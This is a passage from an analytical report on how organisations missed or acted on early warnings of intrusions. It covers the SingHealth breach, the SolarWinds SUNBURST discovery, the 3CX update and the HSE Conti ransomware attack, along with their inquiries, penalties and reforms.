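Wee's part was smaller and in some ways more puzzling. He received information about the intrusion but did not understand its significance or try to find out more. The Committee judged that he "effectively abdicated" to Tan the decision on whether to escalate. Having two people responsible for reporting should have provided some protection if one of them hesitated, but Wee waited for Tan, who was waiting for more certainty.

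### Belief without a response

Lee decided that the evidence mattered, and his message contained most of what a senior manager needed to know: that an intruder was inside, which system the intruder had reached, and that the intrusion was still happening. It went to the right manager and stayed there for five days. This differs from dismissing an alert, because someone believed the evidence but did not pass it on. In June, however, the administrators did not yet believe it.

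Fewer alerts would not have helped Lee, and none of the Committee's five key findings concerns alert volume. The Committee also found that staff lacked resources as well as training, so workload may have played some part. But the people who first saw the logins had time to look into them for two weeks.

The administrators who stopped the theft on 4 July could act without a report from anyone else because they controlled the system under attack, as a typical Tier 1 analyst does not. One of them noticed the queries, and he and his colleagues ended those still running and took measures against new ones. Wiki.sg's *SingHealth data breach (2018)* names one of these colleagues as Katherine Tan, a database administrator, who told the Committee that she had developed a blocking script at around midnight on 5 July. Finding the intruder's other footholds required investigators from outside the database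 team, and someone had to report the attack to them.

### How much the attacker's skill explains

The Committee concluded that the attacker had the characteristics of an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced group that pursues one target patiently, often on behalf of a state. The group had customised malware, an extensive network of machines for controlling it, and a clear goal, mainly to obtain the prime minister's data. It kept up the operation for more than ten months. The evidence for much of this is presumably in the secret report.

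The Committee wrote that staff could have stopped the theft of 1.5 million records if they had recognised the attack and acted. It called the attacker "stealthy but not silent" and did not accept the attacker's skill as an excuse for IHiS. That skill helps to explain why nobody noticed the Citrix logins until the tenth month. It explains much less about why staff didn't stop the attack between 11 and 26 June, when administrators noticed the group's failed attempts to get into the database on four separate days.

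The Committee knew the outcome, which makes the June logins look more obvious than they were. Its case is strongest for 4 July, because Lee's message shows that someone understood what was happening at the time. For mid-June, the only evidence is the sequence of logins and Liang's opinion, which he gave afterwards.

RSIS's *SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, took the report as evidence of "a culture of complacency" at SingHealth and IHiS. That description fits the mismanaged repairs after the penetration test, but it fits Tan less well, since he was worried about the enormous amount of work he expected reporting to cause.

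### Penalties and replies

IHiS dismissed Tan on 14 January 2019 and fined seven members of its management, including Liang, for what it called their collective leadership responsibility, according to The Edge Singapore. The next day the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, fined IHiS S$750,000 for inadequate security and SingHealth S$250,000 as the owner of the database. These were the highest penalties it had ever imposed (PDPC, 2019).

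Liang had defended his staff's ability at the hearings, telling the Committee that he had not seen "any major technical incompetence" among those who testified. He praised their honesty but wanted them to show more initiative. The Committee was harsher and recommended that IHiS significantly improve the competence of its incident responders and appoint a "competent and qualified" incident response manager. Liang put more of the blame on attitudes, while the Committee put more of it on training and rules, which are management's responsibility. The administrators' record supports the Committee, because they showed initiative by pursuing the logins, but no one had taught them what such logins might mean or where to report them.

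The Committee made 16 recommendations. They included a clearer definition of an incident, regular tests of the response plan, agreed channels of communication during an incident, real-time monitoring of patient databases and an advanced security operations centre. Better monitoring might have caught the copying on 27 June instead of a week later. The dismissal made it riskier for Tan's successor to stay silent, but reporting an incident would still bring the late nights Tan dreaded unless IHiS also provided enough people to share them.

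None of the organisations contested the findings. The health minister apologised and agreed with them in the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), and SingHealth's board accepted them in HealthXchange's *singhealth takes responsibility as owner of data*. Tham reported that Liang promised to drive change throughout IHiS. Ivy Ng, SingHealth's chief executive, said the group had reinforced a culture of personal ownership "so that every staff is empowered to identify and report cyber-security threats", although in 2018 junior staff had identified the threat and one had reported it to his manager.

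## SolarWinds, 2020: several partial sightings and one followed to the end

In November 2020 a monitoring system at FireEye, the security company whose tool had flagged the malware at Target, raised an alert about an employee's phone. By 12 December FireEye's investigators had traced it to a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, in software that SolarWinds had sent to about 18,000 customers. A US government agency had already come across the same intruders in May, a think tank in July and another security company in October. Investigators looked into all three cases, and the agency and the second security company both told SolarWinds that its product was behaving strangely, but nobody found the backdoor.

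In the SolarWinds case, several organisations each had part of the evidence and most of them knew nothing about the others, whereas at SingHealth a single manager had the key message.

### A backdoor in a trusted update

SolarWinds' Orion is a set of programs for managing computer networks. It brought in 45% of the company's revenue in 2020, according to the *Complaint* (2023) in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) lawsuit against SolarWinds. An Orion server monitors the other machines on a network and can communicate with them, so an intruder who controls the server is well placed to reach them.

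The SEC dates the break-in at SolarWinds to January 2019, when the intruders logged in through the company's remote-access system with stolen credentials. That autumn they put harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, dated this test to October in his testimony at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021), while the SEC dates it to November. In February 2020 the intruders began adding the real backdoor, which FireEye later named SUNBURST.

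The attackers added the backdoor during the build, the automated process that turns programmers' source code into a finished program, so the source code itself did not contain it. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished program, which let customers' computers verify that the update came from SolarWinds and had not been altered since it was signed. Security experts advise installing updates promptly, and customers who did so with the versions released between March and June 2020 installed the backdoor.

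Mandia told the senators that SUNBURST stayed inactive for its first 11 days so that anyone who noticed its outbound traffic would be less likely to connect it with the update. It also checked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. According to Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain*, its traffic resembled that of the Orion Improvement Program, an ordinary part of the product. SUNBURST let the intruders transfer and run files, restart the machine and disable its services.

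They used this access on only a small share of the 18,000 customers. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* gives the total as nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. The intruders stole keys and passwords that let them log in as employees, then sought email and documents. The American and British governments attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*. Russia denied involvement.

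### The second phone

FireEye's employees needed both a password and a code from their phone to get into the network (two-factor authentication). *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), written testimony for two House committees, describes how this led to the discovery. In late November, staff looked into "a peculiar alert", which showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive the codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out. *Sun Stroke*, a talk about the hack by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes the alert as routine and one that many others would have ignored. The security team asked the employee whether he had registered another device, and he said no.

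The software correctly reported the phone registration, a routine event, but could not tell whether the new phone belonged to the employee or an intruder. The employee knew, and his answer proved that someone else was using his account. The discovery did not depend on clever technology or on an analyst sensing a Russian spy behind the phone. The alert was also unrelated to Orion, and FireEye's own protective software was among the products that SUNBURST shut down.

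An analyst who got FireEye's alert at Target in 2013 had nobody to ask what "malware.binary" was for. An alert about something an employee has supposedly done is much easier to check, because the analyst can ask the employee. FireEye had about 3,300 employees. If each replaced a phone every three years (an invented figure), the company would see about 21 registrations a week, and asking about all of them at five minutes each would take less than two hours. Asking was worthwhile even though the employee would nearly always confirm the registration. The US State Department benefited from a similar habit in 2023, when its staff checked the output of an unreliable rule.

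The team could have just removed the phone and changed the employee's password. That would have dealt with everything in the alert, as deleting the file did for the payroll clerk's laptop, but the intruders would still have had other credentials and the backdoor.

### From the phone to the Orion server

FireEye investigated break-ins for clients, and it handled its own the same way. More than 100 employees worked on it "virtually around the clock" for weeks, according to Mandia. The company already had tools on its network that recorded activity in detail, so the investigators could see what the intruders had done.

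They found little activity. The intruders might spend three hours on FireEye's systems one day and then stay away for a week, Mandia said in testimony quoted in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. They searched for particular keywords and targeted particular people, mainly those who worked with government customers. They logged in to each account with the correct username and password. They also took some of the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

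FireEye found no match for these traces in its records from 17 years of investigations. Neither Microsoft nor the American intelligence agencies it asked had seen the internet addresses used in the attack before. A criminal looking for something to sell would probably have taken more and put less effort into hiding. Mandia concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service and had been told what to collect.

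In an interview for Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021), Mandia said he had suspected Russian foreign intelligence "very early on", because the attack resembled one he had dealt with in the 1990s. He visited the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, just before Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. If his dates are right, this was within days of the alert. FireEye therefore had a good idea of what the intruders wanted well before it knew how they had got in.

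On 8 December the company announced the theft of its tools and released more than 500 countermeasures against them. It still did not know how the attackers had got in. The investigators kept eliminating possibilities until the earliest trace of the intrusion they could find was on an Orion server. They then decompiled the Orion software, converting the finished program back into code that a specialist can read.

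Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that his staff had faced over a million lines of assembly code (low-level processor instructions). The Record reported his figures as 4,000 executable files and "millions of lines". He called the Orion software "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". His staff had spent thousands of hours investigating everything else first. He also mentioned 10,000 hours, but this was the experience that almost every investigator had, not the time spent on this investigation.

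FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), along with ways for others to detect it. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to stop SUNBURST running, using a feature in the backdoor's own code. Some victims still had to find and remove the intruders, who had already set up other ways into their networks.

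### What the government agency saw

The SEC's complaint gives the most detailed public account of the two earlier reports to SolarWinds. Its claims are still allegations, because the SEC dropped the case before trial. Press reports have identified the complaint's "U.S. Government Agency A" as the Justice Department and its "Cybersecurity Firm B" as Palo Alto Networks.

The agency installed Orion in May 2020, while still deciding whether to buy it. It noticed the software trying to contact unknown websites and asked SolarWinds in June to investigate. These attempts were a good reason for suspicion because Orion can do its regular work without an internet connection, as SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later confirmed at the Senate hearing. Senator Ron Wyden said there that the US tax authority had kept its Orion server off the internet, so the malware on it could not reach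 the intruders.

SolarWinds found signs that the attackers had been studying Orion since at least mid-2019, according to the SEC. A member of its engineering team told Timothy Brown, the head of information security, that he was "spooked" by the activity. Brown called it "very concerning" and thought that either an attacker had already been inside the agency's network or someone was examining Orion for ways to use it in larger attacks. The second explanation was close to the truth, and Brown raised it more than five months before FireEye's discovery. But when he raised it, the attackers had already finished their preparations and SolarWinds was distributing the compromised software.

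SolarWinds never found the cause. Its investigators did find "numerous" vulnerabilities in Orion, some of them years old. These may have made the real cause harder to see, because each one might explain a strange event and each needed work to fix. In September an engineering manager asked Brown and others to accept the risk formally, because the security issues had "outstripped the capacity" of the engineers to resolve them. A search for programming mistakes would not have found SUNBURST either, since the intruders had added it after the programmers finished their work.

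According to the press reports, the Justice Department also brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, an incident-response firm that FireEye owned at the time. If so, some of FireEye's specialists had dealt with a compromised Orion server about six months before their colleagues took the software apart. It isn't clear how much of the server they examined or what the department asked them to find out.

### What the think tank's investigators saw

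Volexity, a smaller American security company, spent part of the same year removing the intruders from a US think tank. The group, which Volexity named Dark Halo, broke in three times between late 2019 and July 2020, according to Vumetric's *US think tank breached three times in a row by SolarWinds hackers* (2020).

In one of these intrusions, the attackers got past the two-factor login that protected the think tank's email. According to the American cybersecurity agency CISA, they used a stolen secret key to create a cookie, a small piece of data that made the email server treat them as if they had already passed the two-factor check. This method did not involve a second phone, so an alert like FireEye's would not have caught them.

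Volexity had seen the intruders return after each eviction and go after email, which suggested patient spies with a fixed target. It came to suspect that they had used the think tank's Orion server in the July break-in, but it could not work out how and did not report its suspicion to SolarWinds. This was understandable, because Volexity would have been saying that something was wrong with a product used by thousands of organisations without being able to say what. On 14 December, the day after FireEye published, Volexity connected the break-ins to SUNBURST in *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020).

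The agency had seen a particular program make odd connections, while Volexity knew a good deal about the people responsible. SolarWinds received only the agency's information. It might have taken the connections more seriously if it had also known that a persistent group of spies was apparently using Orion servers to access people's email.

### What SolarWinds could connect in October

In October 2020, the security company that the SEC calls Firm B reported malicious activity by Orion. This time SolarWinds employees connected the report to the agency's case, noticing that in both the attackers had used the same part of Orion, the Business Layer Host, to download malicious files. An email of 14 October said the new case appeared to be "a breach similar to" the agency's, and Brown received it two days later.

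The second report should have made a shared cause seem much more likely. When one customer's Orion server behaves strangely, somebody has most likely broken into that customer's network. But if the same component does the same thing at two unrelated customers, the cause is probably something they share, and both had Orion. The SEC argued that the similarity strongly indicated a breach of SolarWinds' own systems, although an attacker who had found an unknown flaw in Orion could also have exploited it separately at each customer. Either possibility was serious enough to justify an urgent search and a warning to other customers.

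According to the complaint, SolarWinds misled Firm B, a customer that was trying to help. Firm B asked during a call on 5 November whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave this way. Following guidance from his manager, an employee said it had not, and messaged a colleague during the call, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds staff also blamed a known problem that Firm B had supposedly failed to patch. Firm B replied that this looked like an "unknown vulnerability" and urged SolarWinds to treat it as the work of an outside attacker.

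Firm B's experts had correctly rejected the explanation about the patch and were pressing for a proper investigation. If the allegation is accurate, the false answer damaged trust and also kept them from learning about the agency, which would have given them a strong reason to examine Orion itself. They might still have needed weeks to find SUNBURST, and they had their own business to run, but they were about a month ahead of FireEye.

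Brown made the link to both earlier cases as soon as he saw the decompiled code in December, and testified that no further analysis was necessary. The connection was harder to make in the autumn, when nobody at SolarWinds had the code, but his staff had already recognised the similarity by then. In October they still lacked an explanation, and they needed someone to keep looking until they had one.

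The SEC complaint listed other warnings from 2020. In the first half of the year, attackers broke into at least nine companies that managed networks with a different SolarWinds product, each time using a correct password on the first attempt. SolarWinds considered whether someone had stolen its database of customer credentials but could not tell. The complaint does not establish that the SUNBURST intruders were responsible for these attacks, so they are weak evidence that SolarWinds missed the backdoor. They better support the conclusion that its security staff had several unexplained problems to deal with at once.

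### How the SEC's case ended

The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud on 30 October 2023. It argued that they had misled investors about the company's security, including by leaving the two customers' reports out of the announcement of SUNBURST. The SEC had never before brought such a case against an individual head of security. SolarWinds called the charges "unfounded" in a statement to Gately (*SolarWinds, CISO Facing SEC Charges in Connection with Massive Sunburst Attack*, 2023).

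*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case in July 2024. He rejected the claims about the announcement because the company had written it partway through an investigation and the SEC was relying on hindsight. He also rejected the claim that SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for telling management about incidents, holding that its misclassification of two incidents did not amount to "systemic deficiencies".

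That ruling concerned securities law. Two misclassified incidents can be too few to prove that a company's procedures are unlawful, but a backdoor can still go undetected if those incidents were the evidence of it.

The remaining claims were about a statement on SolarWinds' website that described its passwords and access controls. In July 2025 the two sides told the judge they had agreed to settle in principle, but they never completed the settlement. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion". Ramakrishna said his team had "acted with integrity throughout", according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. No court decided whether the employee lied on the call in November. The messages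 the SEC quoted are still the best public evidence of what SolarWinds staff thought at the time, though the SEC chose them to support its case.

### Method, expertise or luck

Luck played a part in FireEye's discovery. The company traced the earliest sign of the intrusion to the spring of 2020, so the intruders had been in its network for months before they registered the phone. The government agency noticed Orion's odd behaviour much sooner, within weeks of installing it. If the intruders had bypassed FireEye's two-factor login with a forged cookie, as they did at the think tank, there would have been no second phone for FireEye to ask about.

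Intruders who work in 100 organisations give 100 security teams a chance to catch them. If each team has only a 3% chance of tracing the intrusion to its source, and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. On those assumptions, somebody was likely to find the backdoor, even though FireEye in particular was not.

Both assumptions are generous, though. The intruders took the same precautions everywhere, so one team's failure to detect them suggested that others would fail too. Few victims had people who could read a million lines of assembly code. Senator Marco Rubio thought the operation might still have been running in February 2021 if FireEye had not investigated its alert, and nothing in the three earlier cases suggests that anyone else was close to finding the backdoor.

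Expertise explains more. Dark Reading reported Mandia's view that the experience must be "totally frustrating" for victims who don't have hundreds of specialists to investigate. Jake Williams, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that he would have been compromised too if he had run SolarWinds' software. Yet Volexity and Firm B also had skilled investigators, and Mandiant had apparently helped the Justice Department, and none of those investigations uncovered the whole attack.

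FireEye probably succeeded where they failed because it was willing to spend more and could investigate more freely. It was searching its own network with its own recording tools, and nobody could tell it to stop. An outside firm usually has a client who wants the intruder removed and the bill kept down. The intruders had also done more at FireEye than they seem to have done at the agency, and had left more traces.

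FireEye's early judgment about the intruders justified that effort. It believed that a foreign intelligence service had been reading its documents by a route nobody had found, and could therefore return whenever it liked. Assigning 100 people to the case and taking a supplier's product apart would have been hard to justify if FireEye had thought an ordinary criminal had stolen one password. The employee's answer about his phone started the investigation, but FireEye kept going until only the Orion server was left because of who it believed the intruders were.

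Most organisations could ask the same question about the phone, but very few could decompile the software, so the rest have to report what they know to someone who can. The agency and Firm B were right to report to SolarWinds, which had the source code, the build system and reports from other customers. Their investigations then depended on SolarWinds treating the reports as possible signs of an attack on itself.

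### Why nobody combined the sightings

In November Mandia was sure that FireEye could not be the first victim, and was puzzled that he was "not hearing anything from anyone". At least three other organisations had information that they could have given him. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the companies and the government all had "slices" of the story, and that only the attacker knew all of it.

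Some of the obstacles were legal. Smith said that Microsoft's contracts prevented it from telling one part of the US government that intruders had attacked another part. Microsoft had to ask each agency to pass on the news. Mandia pointed out that companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity if they report a breach, and asked for a confidential way to share what they find. He said a company may have useful information about an attacker on the first day but not understand its own incident until three months later.

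The intruders also made it hard to link one victim's breach to another's. Security teams commonly share the internet addresses that an attacker uses, so that others can search their own records for them. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, testified that these intruders used different addresses for each victim. Two victims who compared lists of addresses would have found no match. To see the connection, they would have had to describe to each other what the intruders did, such as making Orion's Business Layer Host download files. The intruders also worked from servers in the United States, where the NSA is not allowed to monitor domestic networks.

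Mandia's visit to the NSA shows that sharing an incomplete case can help. He went before he knew anything about Orion, and Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, later said that FireEye's information had helped the agency uncover more of the operation and cut it short. Volexity also had an incomplete case in July, but there was no confidential channel of the kind that Mandia later asked Congress to create.

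### 3CX, 2023: a flagged update

In March 2023, intruders put malicious code into signed versions of the desktop app made by 3CX, which sells telephone software to businesses. Around 22 March, security products on customers' computers began to raise alerts about the app or block it. Customers asked on 3CX's forum whether these were false positives, and many people at first treated them as such. 3CX's support staff referred customers to the makers of the security products. About a week passed before security researchers announced that the app was malicious and 3CX told customers to remove it. The signature made a false positive seem more likely, since security tools do sometimes flag legitimate software, but SolarWinds had already shown that a company can sign a backdoor without knowing it. A faulty detection rule and a malicious update would both produce identical alerts from many customers,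 so somebody had to examine the app to find out which it was.

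## Ireland's health service, 2021: warnings spread across hospitals and suppliers

At about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May 2021, criminals set off the Conti ransomware on computers at Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and at six hospitals on the same network. Since 10 May, two hospitals, the Department of Health and the HSE's antivirus supplier had learned of suspicious activity on their own or the HSE's systems. The supplier and one of the hospitals had written to the HSE. HSE staff looked into the hospital's warning and decided, about twelve hours before the ransomware ran, that the activity had started at the hospital, but the intruders had reached the hospital from the HSE.

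The Irish organisations shared a network, whereas most victims of the SolarWinds intruders had no reason to talk to each other. The organisation at the centre of the Irish network received a warning.

The main account is *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consulting firm PwC and that the HSE (2021) published in December. PwC relied on a forensic investigation by Mandiant for the intruders' movements and did not repeat that work. The review identifies hospitals by letter, not name. *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later identified Hospital A, the one that warned the HSE, as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.

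### One network, many owners

Some of Ireland's 54 acute public hospitals belong to the HSE. The others, called voluntary hospitals, are separate legal bodies that receive state money and have their own IT teams. Both kinds connect to the National Healthcare Network, which the HSE manages. In 2021 this network was largely "flat", with few internal barriers, so that staff could easily reach the applications they needed. Many of the organisations had also set up trust relationships between their systems, so a doctor who logged in at a voluntary hospital could open shared national records without logging in again. An intruder with a stolen password could use the same links.

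Each organisation's security therefore depended on the others'. But the HSE could not require every organisation on the network to install particular safeguards, and there was no minimum standard for connecting.

Nobody was watching the whole network either. The HSE had no SOC and no single person in charge of cybersecurity. About 15 staff worked in security roles, two of them students, and most had a background in general IT. The Security Operations team had five people, which is one shift at a fairly small SOC by the ICO's staffing figures, and the HSE had more than 70,000 devices. Its most senior cybersecurity specialist was busy with the COVID-19 vaccination system. One interviewee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time".

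The HSE relied on a single antivirus product to detect intruders and had not installed it on every machine. It had set the product only to monitor its servers, so the product recorded malicious activity there without blocking it. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, an outside company monitored the antivirus from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. each day, with someone on call at other times.

The HSE's leaders knew about some of this. Their risk register rated a serious cybersecurity problem as 75% likely. A presentation to the board in November 2020 listed many of the weaknesses but did not connect them to the risk of ransomware spreading across the whole health service.

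### From one workstation to the servers

The intrusion began when an HSE employee opened an Excel file on 18 March, two days after receiving it by email. The antivirus on the employee's workstation had gone more than a year without an update to its list of known malware. On 23 March the intruders made sure they would keep their access after a restart.

On 31 March the antivirus detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords, on this workstation, but it was in monitor mode and let both run. This was probably the HSE's best chance to stop the attack with little effort. The intruders had not yet reached a server, and Mandiant found no significant activity by them for the next five weeks. Somebody who read the alert could have taken one computer off the network, changed the passwords used on it and checked where else those accounts had logged in. Finding Mimikatz is also a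 strong sign that an intruder plans to use stolen passwords to log in elsewhere.

It is uncertain whether anyone at the HSE could have read the alert, because the ransomware later encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts. The HSE could not recover the server, so nobody could establish which detections had reached the central console.

Target had also turned off automatic malware removal, but two of its teams were supposed to review what the tool found. The HSE used monitor mode without trained analysts to decide what to do about detections. PwC gives no reason for the setting, though a hospital has good reason to worry that antivirus software will stop a clinical program by mistake. Blocking the two tools on 31 March would have interrupted the intruders but might not have removed them, since they had already set up a way to return.

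Mandiant attributed the phishing email to one criminal group and the later activity to another. This is common in ransomware attacks, where one group specialises in breaking into organisations and another in extortion. A handover between the two might explain the quiet weeks, although PwC does not say so.

The activity resumed on 7 May. The intruders used powerful administrator accounts for the first time, explored the network and broke into HSE servers. The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on several more over the following days. Between 8 and 12 May the intruders got into seven hospitals. They eventually compromised 180 systems, and the accounts they took over included 26 with domain administrator rights. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2021) later reported that traces of Cobalt Strike suggested the intruders had used it to move through the network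 before running the ransomware.

PwC described the intruders as noisy and their methods as well known, and thought that a team with modern monitoring tools would almost certainly have caught them. The US health department's briefing *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022) counted at least 40 Conti incidents in healthcare worldwide in 2021.

### Five warnings in four days

After the intruders reached the servers, five warnings passed between organisations. The details come from PwC, except for the names of the companies that helped the Department of Health, which come from the Comptroller and Auditor General.

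| Date in May | Who had the warning | Whom they told, and what they asked for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hospital C, whose antivirus had detected Cobalt Strike on two systems | Its security supplier, which it asked whether to be concerned | The supplier said the risk was low, and Hospital C did not start an investigation |
| 12 | The HSE's antivirus supplier, which had alerts from two HSE servers | The HSE's Security Operations team, which it asked to run a full scan | The HSE ran the scans the same day |
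| 12 (evening) | Beaumont Hospital, which had found intruders in its network | The office of the HSE's chief information officer, which it asked about two network addresses | The HSE traced the addresses to its own servers but blamed Beaumont |
| 13 | The HSE's antivirus supplier, which had found unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May | The Security Operations team, with no specific request on record | The team asked the server team to restart servers |
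| 13 | Sophos, which monitored the Department of Health's network and had found two pieces of malware | The Department | The Department called the NCSC, hired Grant Thornton and installed EDR |

Hospital C was right to ask about the suspicious activity, but its supplier gave a poor answer. The activity was on a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a Windows network, and an attacker's tool there suggests that somebody already has an administrator's password. The supplier reasoned that the antivirus had dealt with the threat, but according to PwC's timeline the antivirus had failed to quarantine the files. Four days later the ransomware encrypted systems at Hospital C. PwC mentions no message from Hospital C to the HSE, which might have taken Beaumont's warning more seriously if a second hospital had reported the same thing.

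The HSE's own supplier sent its first email five days after the antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on the servers. Neither review explains the delay. The subject line was "Threat Not Handled", and the HSE did what the email asked. But as with the payroll clerk's laptop, a scan could not shut out someone with stolen passwords. The next day's email described a much bigger problem, and the Security Operations team responded by asking for servers to be restarted. Restarting a server stops a program that exists only in its memory and sometimes lets antivirus software finish removing a file, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen administrator account.

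The alerts were significant even on their own. Cobalt Strike on six servers in one day is strong evidence of an intruder unless the organisation has hired someone to test its defences, and the HSE could have checked whether it had. The number of alerts doesn't explain the response on 12 and 13 May, because the supplier had already picked out the ones that mattered. PwC blamed a lack of expertise to understand the detections and the lack of any process for deciding what to do about them. The HSE had no written plan for responding to a cyberattack, and nobody used the "critical incident response service" it had under contract, apparently with the same supplier.

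### "Not the other way around"

Late on 12 May, Beaumont warned the HSE that intruders had got into its network and that it suspected the activity was coming from the HSE. PwC cites emails timed at 23:36 and 23:53, one with the subject "Recognise these addresses??".

On 13 May, HSE staff found that both addresses belonged to HSE servers, as Beaumont had suspected. Yet an internal email at 12:47 that day concluded that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around".

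PwC calls the HSE's investigation "IT-centric" but does not explain how the staff got the direction wrong. The network may have made the mistake easier to make. The intruders were by then active in both organisations, and many of the trust relationships ran both ways, so staff could have found suspicious connections in either direction. Beaumont was also the organisation that had reported malware, which may have made it look like the source.

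The antivirus had detected Cobalt Strike on HSE servers on 7 May, four days before the first sign of the intruders at Beaumont, which strongly suggested that they had reached the HSE first. On 12 May, the supplier told the Security Operations team about threats on two HSE servers, hours before Beaumont asked about two HSE addresses. PwC does not say whether these were the same two servers, but it found that the HSE never linked Beaumont's warning to the supplier's.

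The HSE's mistaken conclusion that an intruder at a large hospital was attacking it over a shared network should still have led to an emergency response, because it meant the HSE was under attack. But the HSE did not ask the NCSC or an outside incident-response firm for help. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reported that this was because of the mistake, whereas PwC says only that the HSE did not seek help after making it. Mistaking the direction of the attack doesn't fully explain why the HSE didn't ask for help, since an organisation has every reason to do so when the threat comes from outside. Perhaps the staff thought that Beaumont had the problem and would have to fix it.

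### What Beaumont and the Department did differently

Beaumont brought in an incident-response firm on 12 May, even though its antivirus had already deleted malware from several machines the day before. It reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and used its existing security software to contain the intruders. The password reset was the most important difference from the HSE's response, because it removed access that the intruders would have kept after any scan.

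The Department of Health had less time to respond. Intruders entered its network on 11 May, and Sophos raised an alert on 13 May. The Department contacted the NCSC that day and, with Grant Thornton's help, installed EDR on most of its systems. When the intruders tried to run the ransomware on 14 May, the EDR software blocked it on the vast majority of systems.

The attack still harmed both organisations. The intruders had opened files on Beaumont's systems before the hospital contained the intrusion, and PwC lists Beaumont among the organisations whose data they could access. The Department took its email offline as a precaution and did not restore it until 20 May.

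Beaumont and the Department both had their networks monitored and could bring in specialists quickly. This did not require a large budget or modern systems. Beaumont's IT was so fragile that its patient administration system was due to stop working at the end of 2025. The Department had tendered for a monitoring service that cost €61,000 over three years. The HSE also had an outside supplier monitoring its antivirus software, and that supplier eventually warned it. The HSE treated the supplier's emails as a request for maintenance, whereas when Sophos called the Department, it treated the malware as a possible attack and asked for help.

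But the Department and Beaumont also had an easier job, since each was defending only its own network. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and no central register of them. At least 30,000 were running the obsolete Windows 7, so installing EDR on most of its devices within a day would have been very hard.

PwC thought the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as the other two did, especially after the warnings from Beaumont and the supplier. This is convincing if the HSE had begun responding on 7 May, but less so if it had begun on the afternoon of 13 May. By then the intruders controlled so many administrator accounts that the HSE might have needed to disconnect the whole network, disrupting hospitals across the country on the evidence of a few emails. It did disconnect the network on 14 May, after several hospitals had reported encrypted systems.

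The HSE could at least have phoned the NCSC on 13 May, as the Department did. The HSE asked for help the next morning, and Mandiant was working on the incident less than eight hours after the first report from a hospital.

### Disruption and cost

The HSE's managers estimated that the ransomware encrypted 80% of its IT environment. To contain it, the HSE switched off all its systems and disconnected the network from the internet, so even hospitals the ransomware had not touched lost access to national systems. Staff across the health service lost email, patient records and laboratory systems, and went back to pen and paper.

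On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, one of them on Beaumont's campus. Hospitals could take new X-rays but couldn't look up old ones. One surgeon rang a GP to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Emergency care continued, and the online vaccination system was offline for only a few hours.

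The criminals demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not pay, but the criminals posted a decryption tool on 20 May. Even with the tool, the HSE took until mid-August to decrypt all its servers, and by 21 September it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC thought it highly likely that, without the tool, recovery would have taken considerably longer and the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data.

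The amount of data stolen is less certain. HHS puts it at 700 gigabytes. Mandiant found no conclusive evidence that files left the HSE's systems, but the criminals published samples, so they certainly had some.

The Comptroller and Auditor General put the HSE's costs in 2021 at €51 million. That figure excludes the voluntary hospitals and the time HSE staff spent restoring systems and typing up paper records. Beaumont estimated its own additional costs at €512,000, and the Department spent a little under €1 million.

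The HSE identified the breach 57 days after the first infection, when the criminals deployed ransomware that no victim could overlook. The auditor's report compares this with an average of 207 days in an IBM survey of 550 organisations. The comparison makes the HSE look better at detecting breaches than it was, because the criminals chose when it would find out.

### The reforms

PwC made 83 main recommendations, which the HSE's board accepted. They included appointing a head of cybersecurity, creating a central monitoring team and adopting a "code of connection" that set minimum security standards for every organisation on the network. PwC also recommended written responsibilities for reporting security events between organisations, and one process for responding to alerts from any of them. Under such a process, the reports from Hospital C, Beaumont and the antivirus supplier should all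 have gone to the same team, though someone on it would still have needed to recognise that Cobalt Strike on a server could mean an attack.

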